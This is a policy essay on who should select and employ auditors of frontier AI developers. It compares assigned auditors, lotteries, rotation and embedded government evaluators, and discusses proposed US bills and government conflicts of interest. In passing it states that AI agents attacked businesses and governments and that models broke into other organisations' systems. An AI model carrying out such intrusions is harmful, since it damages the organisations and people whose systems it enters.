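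People also move between the institutions that write rules and the companies that follow them. Tino Cuéllar, a contributor to the report, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, now works for OpenAI. These moves suggest that developers will have experienced people to defend any early rule that suits them, though this doesn't discredit the report.

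Auditors may also defend such rules. By 2031, an audit firm might have three years of fees from Tarn, a team trained on Tarn's systems and a plan to renew the contract. If Illinois then proposed to assign auditors, both the firm and Tarn would have reasons to object, and they could honestly warn that the change would disrupt the audits. Such arrangements can last a long time. Manufacturers still propose their own auditors under the EU's tobacco rules.

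California is the best counterexample so far. Its experts recommended licences and raised the possibility of assigned auditors ten weeks after Governor Newsom signed laws that included neither. But they did so after AI agents had attacked businesses and governments, which put unusual pressure on politicians. The legislature has not yet passed their recommendations.

The wording of a state's rules partly determines how easily the state can tighten them. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt stricter independence standards without a new law, although the exemption for accountants would weaken them. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. The audit clause in Illinois gives officials no comparable power, so the legislature would have to change a conflict rule that proved too weak.

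It therefore seems reasonable to be flexible at first about test methods and about who may work on an audit, as long as the auditor discloses any conflicts of interest. Both rules can become stricter as more people enter the field. Waiting to decide who chooses the auditor is riskier, because developers and their auditors would both lose something if the state later took that choice away from developers. A legislature that isn't ready to appoint auditors could let developers choose for the first two or three audits and have that right expire unless it votes to renew it, but Illinois set no expiration date.

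## Auditors appointed by someone other than the company

A law can take the choice of auditor away from developers in at least five ways. A regulator can assign an auditor to each developer, or hold a lottery among qualified firms, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It can let the developer nominate several firms and pick one of them. It can require rotation, so that the developer must change auditors after a set time. Or public employees can do the audit themselves. All five leave the developer with some influence:

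| Method | What Tarn loses | What Tarn keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The power to hire and dismiss its auditor | Control of access, and the chance to offer the auditor other work |
| Lottery | The same, and any hope of lobbying for a particular firm | The same, and a chance to lobby over who enters the pool |
| Nomination | The final choice | The power to leave out strict firms |
| Rotation | The power to promise fees beyond the time limit | The choice of each new auditor |
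| Public employees | Control over fees as well as the choice | Control of access, job offers and political lobbying |

Letting a company nominate auditors for the regulator to choose from is a weak safeguard. If three of ten qualified firms are lenient, Tarn can nominate those three, and the regulator will have to pick a lenient one. Rotation alone is also weak, since Gujarat's auditors misreported despite a three-year rotation limit. Rotation works better when combined with assignment or a lottery.

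### What nine other industries do

Stein and colleagues studied when governments take over auditing. For each of nine regimes, they picked a typical product or security system, such as a civil aircraft or the computer defences of a nuclear plant. They used rough proxies to rate each industry low, medium or high on factors that might affect who should audit it. For example, they judged how uncertain the risks were partly by the share of relevant technical standards still in development.

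Stein and colleagues distinguish four types of auditor: the company's own staff, auditors the company selects, auditors the government appoints, and public bodies. Company-selected and government-appointed auditors both want repeat business, which gives the former a reason to be lenient and, ideally, the latter a reason to do good work. Stein and colleagues add that many government-appointed auditors still have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also do consulting.

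Public bodies were more involved where risks were uncertain and information was sensitive, and in concentrated industries. An agency can't test every model of radio device itself, but it could examine a handful of AI developers.

Advanced AI is harder to place on this scale. The 2024 ratings, which run from 1 (low) to 3 (high), averaged 1.43 for accounting, 2.43 for aviation and 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. Advanced AI's average ranged from 1.7 to 2.86, because it wasn't yet an established industry and several of its ratings were uncertain. Models have since broken into other organisations' systems, which makes the low end harder to defend.

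To estimate how many officials AI auditing would need, Stein and colleagues took the staff of American public bodies and scaled the numbers to the size of the US generative AI industry, then about $25 billion:

| Regime | Actual staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
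| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They conclude that a country like the United States could need hundreds of auditing staff, but they call this a rough first approximation. The estimate is rough because the method assumes that staff should grow with revenue. In the nuclear row, this scales forty people up to more than a thousand, though doubling every developer's sales wouldn't double the number of models to test.

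A different calculation gives a similar answer. Stein and colleagues think that gathering evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, so testing five developers for four threats each could take up to 240 people if all the tests ran at once. They suggest that agencies prepare for surges by keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms, with terms agreed in advance.

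### The case for appointment in *Outsider Oversight*

Raji and colleagues think that a regulator or an accreditation body should pick the auditor, or that a central fund should pay. They base this on the studies of pollution audits, car inspections, credit ratings and factory audits. They argue that an outside audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from an internal one if the company also decides the scope and access, and little happens after the audit.

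Their survey of ten existing systems of outside auditing, mostly American, also shows how rare the remedy is. In six of them, the audited companies choose and pay private firms to do the audits. In the other four, the regulator chooses the auditors and public bodies do the work, much as they do under the EU's exception for police AI systems. None of the ten has a regulator assigning private auditors to companies. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this can work, but legislators have few permanent examples to copy.

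Three of the four public systems begin an audit in response to a complaint or a sign of risk, and only nursing homes get regular inspections. Raji and colleagues attribute this to limited staff. A regulator that waited for complaints about frontier AI might start its audit after the damage had occurred, so a law that relies on public employees would need to specify how often they inspect.

Raji and colleagues also want an oversight board modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. The board could discipline auditors, require rotation and stop them from selling other services to the companies they check. Without the ban on other services, Tarn could reward an assigned auditor with a consulting contract.

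### Government evaluators inside AI companies

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would give much of the work to public employees. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

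According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The two rival bills, the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would leave the testing to independent verification organizations.

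The tests would cover internal use as well as public release. Tarn might let its own researchers use a model for months before selling it, and a test tied to the release date would miss that period.

Dario Amodei proposed something similar on 30 November. The law he outlined would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" and let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The difference is who employs the evaluators. Anthropic invited METR's team and could legally ask it to leave, but it could not dismiss a federal official.

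The bill may be a long way from taking effect. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but AP expects them to struggle, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in July 2027, the evaluators might not start work until January 2029, a year after audits become compulsory in Illinois.

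Federal testing currently depends on developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements almost two years earlier. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the June executive order on early access expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval of new models. So CAISI can test what a developer hands over, but it has no general power to demand a model or the records behind it.

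CAISI also lacks a secure legal basis, because Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The June draft law that FedScoop describes would have authorised CAISI and $100 million a year for it. At AVERI's rate of about $460,000 per person, that would pay for roughly 220 people. This is within the range that Stein and colleagues had in mind, although some of the staff would be writing guidelines instead of testing models.

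The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that while there are roughly five frontier developers, relying on government assessments could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors from scratch. It also warns that a testing requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

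### Five developers and four auditors

Some people object that there aren't enough qualified auditors for anyone to appoint. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A government that wanted several hundred evaluators would need about as many people as the whole field of independent testing now employs.

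The shortage of auditors is a serious problem, but letting developers choose their own auditors doesn't create more of them. Central appointment may make better use of the few there are, because a regulator can see every developer's conflicts of interest at once.

Suppose a regulator oversees Tarn and four other developers, called Brack, Corrie, Dunn and Esk. Only four auditors qualify: North, South, East and West. Each can audit at most two developers a year. East built safety tests for Tarn and Brack, and West's main investor also owns large shares of both Tarn and Corrie.

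| Developer | Auditors without a conflict | Drawn in year one | Possible in year two if auditors must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | North, South | North | South |
| Brack | North, South, West | South | North, West |
| Corrie | North, South, East | East | North, South |
| Dunn | All four | West | North, South, East |
| Esk | All four | North | South, East, West |

Without conflicts, there would be 600 ways to assign each developer one auditor. The conflicts reduce this to 158, which is still plenty for a lottery, but Tarn can only be assigned North or South.

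If Tarn draws last, Brack and Corrie may already have drawn North, and Dunn and Esk South, which fills both firms and leaves Tarn without an auditor. The regulator can avoid this by drawing for Tarn first, or by picking one of the 158 complete assignments at random. If the developers hired auditors separately, Tarn could also be left without one by hiring too late.

Yearly rotation makes the shortage much worse. After the draw in the table, only 21 assignments are possible in the second year, and all of them make South the auditor for Tarn. North returns to Tarn in the third year, so Tarn always knows which auditor is next. If the rules barred auditors from returning to a company for two years after each audit, Tarn would have no eligible auditor in the third year.

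Tarn could also exploit the conflict rules. If South is known to be strict, Tarn could commission a research project from it, which would disqualify South as Tarn's auditor. Only North could then audit Tarn in the first year and, with yearly rotation, no firm could in the second. A law that provides for appointed auditors should therefore bar firms in the pool from taking other paid work from any developer in the scheme. It could also let officials audit Tarn and leave the other four developers to private firms.

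### Slower audits and less familiar auditors

An appointed auditor might delay a release because the regulator was slow to appoint it or lacked the staff to read its report. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would set a deadline to prevent this kind of delay. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, access to powerful models before release. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more, and that the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

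The deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers, but an agency with too few staff would let models through unexamined. The deadline could also reward Tarn for handing over its training records on day 25. A fairer rule would pause the countdown while the developer still owed the agency documents.

The regulator can avoid most of the delay by appointing an auditor for a period of years instead of one release at a time, so that the auditor is already in place when a model is ready. Letting companies choose their own auditors doesn't guarantee a quick audit. The companies in the White House accord must hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan points out that those auditors have no deadline for finishing.

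A newly appointed auditor will also know less about Tarn than one that has worked there for years. Raji and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between expertise and bias. Food safety inspectors who often visit the same plant may understand it better, but they face more social pressure and more chances of a bribe. The evidence on rotation is mixed. One study found few benefits from changing the lead partner on a financial audit, though companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change, perhaps because someone new had examined them.

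A non-renewable term of about three years seems a reasonable compromise. The auditor would have time to learn how Tarn works and couldn't extend its stay by being lenient. Tarn would need a new auditor only in the fourth year, and by then East's work on Tarn's tests might be too old to count as a conflict. The outgoing auditor could hand its working papers to the next one.

Raji and colleagues cite a study in which credit rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients. This is a concern for evaluators based inside a company, since an embedded official would deal with Tarn's staff every day. To limit this risk, the government could move individual officials between developers every few years, while the agency kept its knowledge of each company.

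### Who might leak the company's secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about outsiders reading their files. One outside firm sees the material whether Tarn or a regulator picks it, so having a regulator appoint the auditor doesn't necessarily add to the risk. Rotating auditors increases the risk, because under yearly rotation two firms would know Tarn's secrets within two years.

Where the testing happens may matter more than who does it. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Each copy held outside the company would also have to be secured. The SAFE AI Act proposes that officials work inside the company, where they could run most of their tests without taking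 the weights away.

Stein and colleagues suggest security clearances for auditors who examine the internals of highly capable models. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can't replace government reviews, partly because they lack such clearances, but a government could clear the staff of firms it wanted to use. Clearances would take time and, at first, further shrink the pool of available auditors. They also do little to stop an evaluator from taking what she has learned to a rival developer, so public employees need cooling-off periods as much as private auditors do.

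### When the government is a customer or an opponent

The hardest objection to answer is that the government has its own interests. It buys AI, regulates it, promotes it abroad and sometimes has disputes with the companies that make it. If officials choose Tarn's auditor, they could pick a lenient one to get a model they want, or a hostile one to punish Tarn.

This worry has already arisen in practice with Anthropic. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The think tank Third Way says in *Check Before Launch* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to the restricted model, Fable 5, but met a vastly different response. It asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish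 Anthropic after their falling-out. The administration did not explain why it lifted the restrictions, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had become safer.

The government's needs as a customer can also affect its decisions. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House objected when Anthropic planned to give 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model. The White House cited national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

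The draft SAFE AI Act would house its evaluators in the Commerce Department and let the Commerce Secretary block a developer's model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, influenced his decisions about one of Nvidia's customers. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure in that case. Whatever the investigation finds, Nvidia sells chips to many developers, so a secretary with financial ties to Nvidia could have a conflict of interest when deciding whether to block a model.

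These are strong reasons to limit what any one official can decide, but they don't justify giving the choice back to Tarn, which has at least as much at stake in the result. A public lottery helps most, because neither a friendly nor a hostile minister can influence the draw. Tarn could object to a firm over a specific conflict of interest, such as work for a competitor, and the regulator would draw again.

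A law can also separate the audit from the power to stop a model. Reuters reports that Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge for a suspension and forbid other agencies to order one. The judge would see evidence from evaluators registered with the department, whom the developers could pay as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Congress could keep the judge's role but assign the evaluators by lottery.

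The government would still decide which firms enter the pool, and an administration could use that power to keep out strict auditors or reward its friends. The law should therefore set the entry criteria, make the regulator publish its reasons for each decision, and let a rejected firm appeal to a court.
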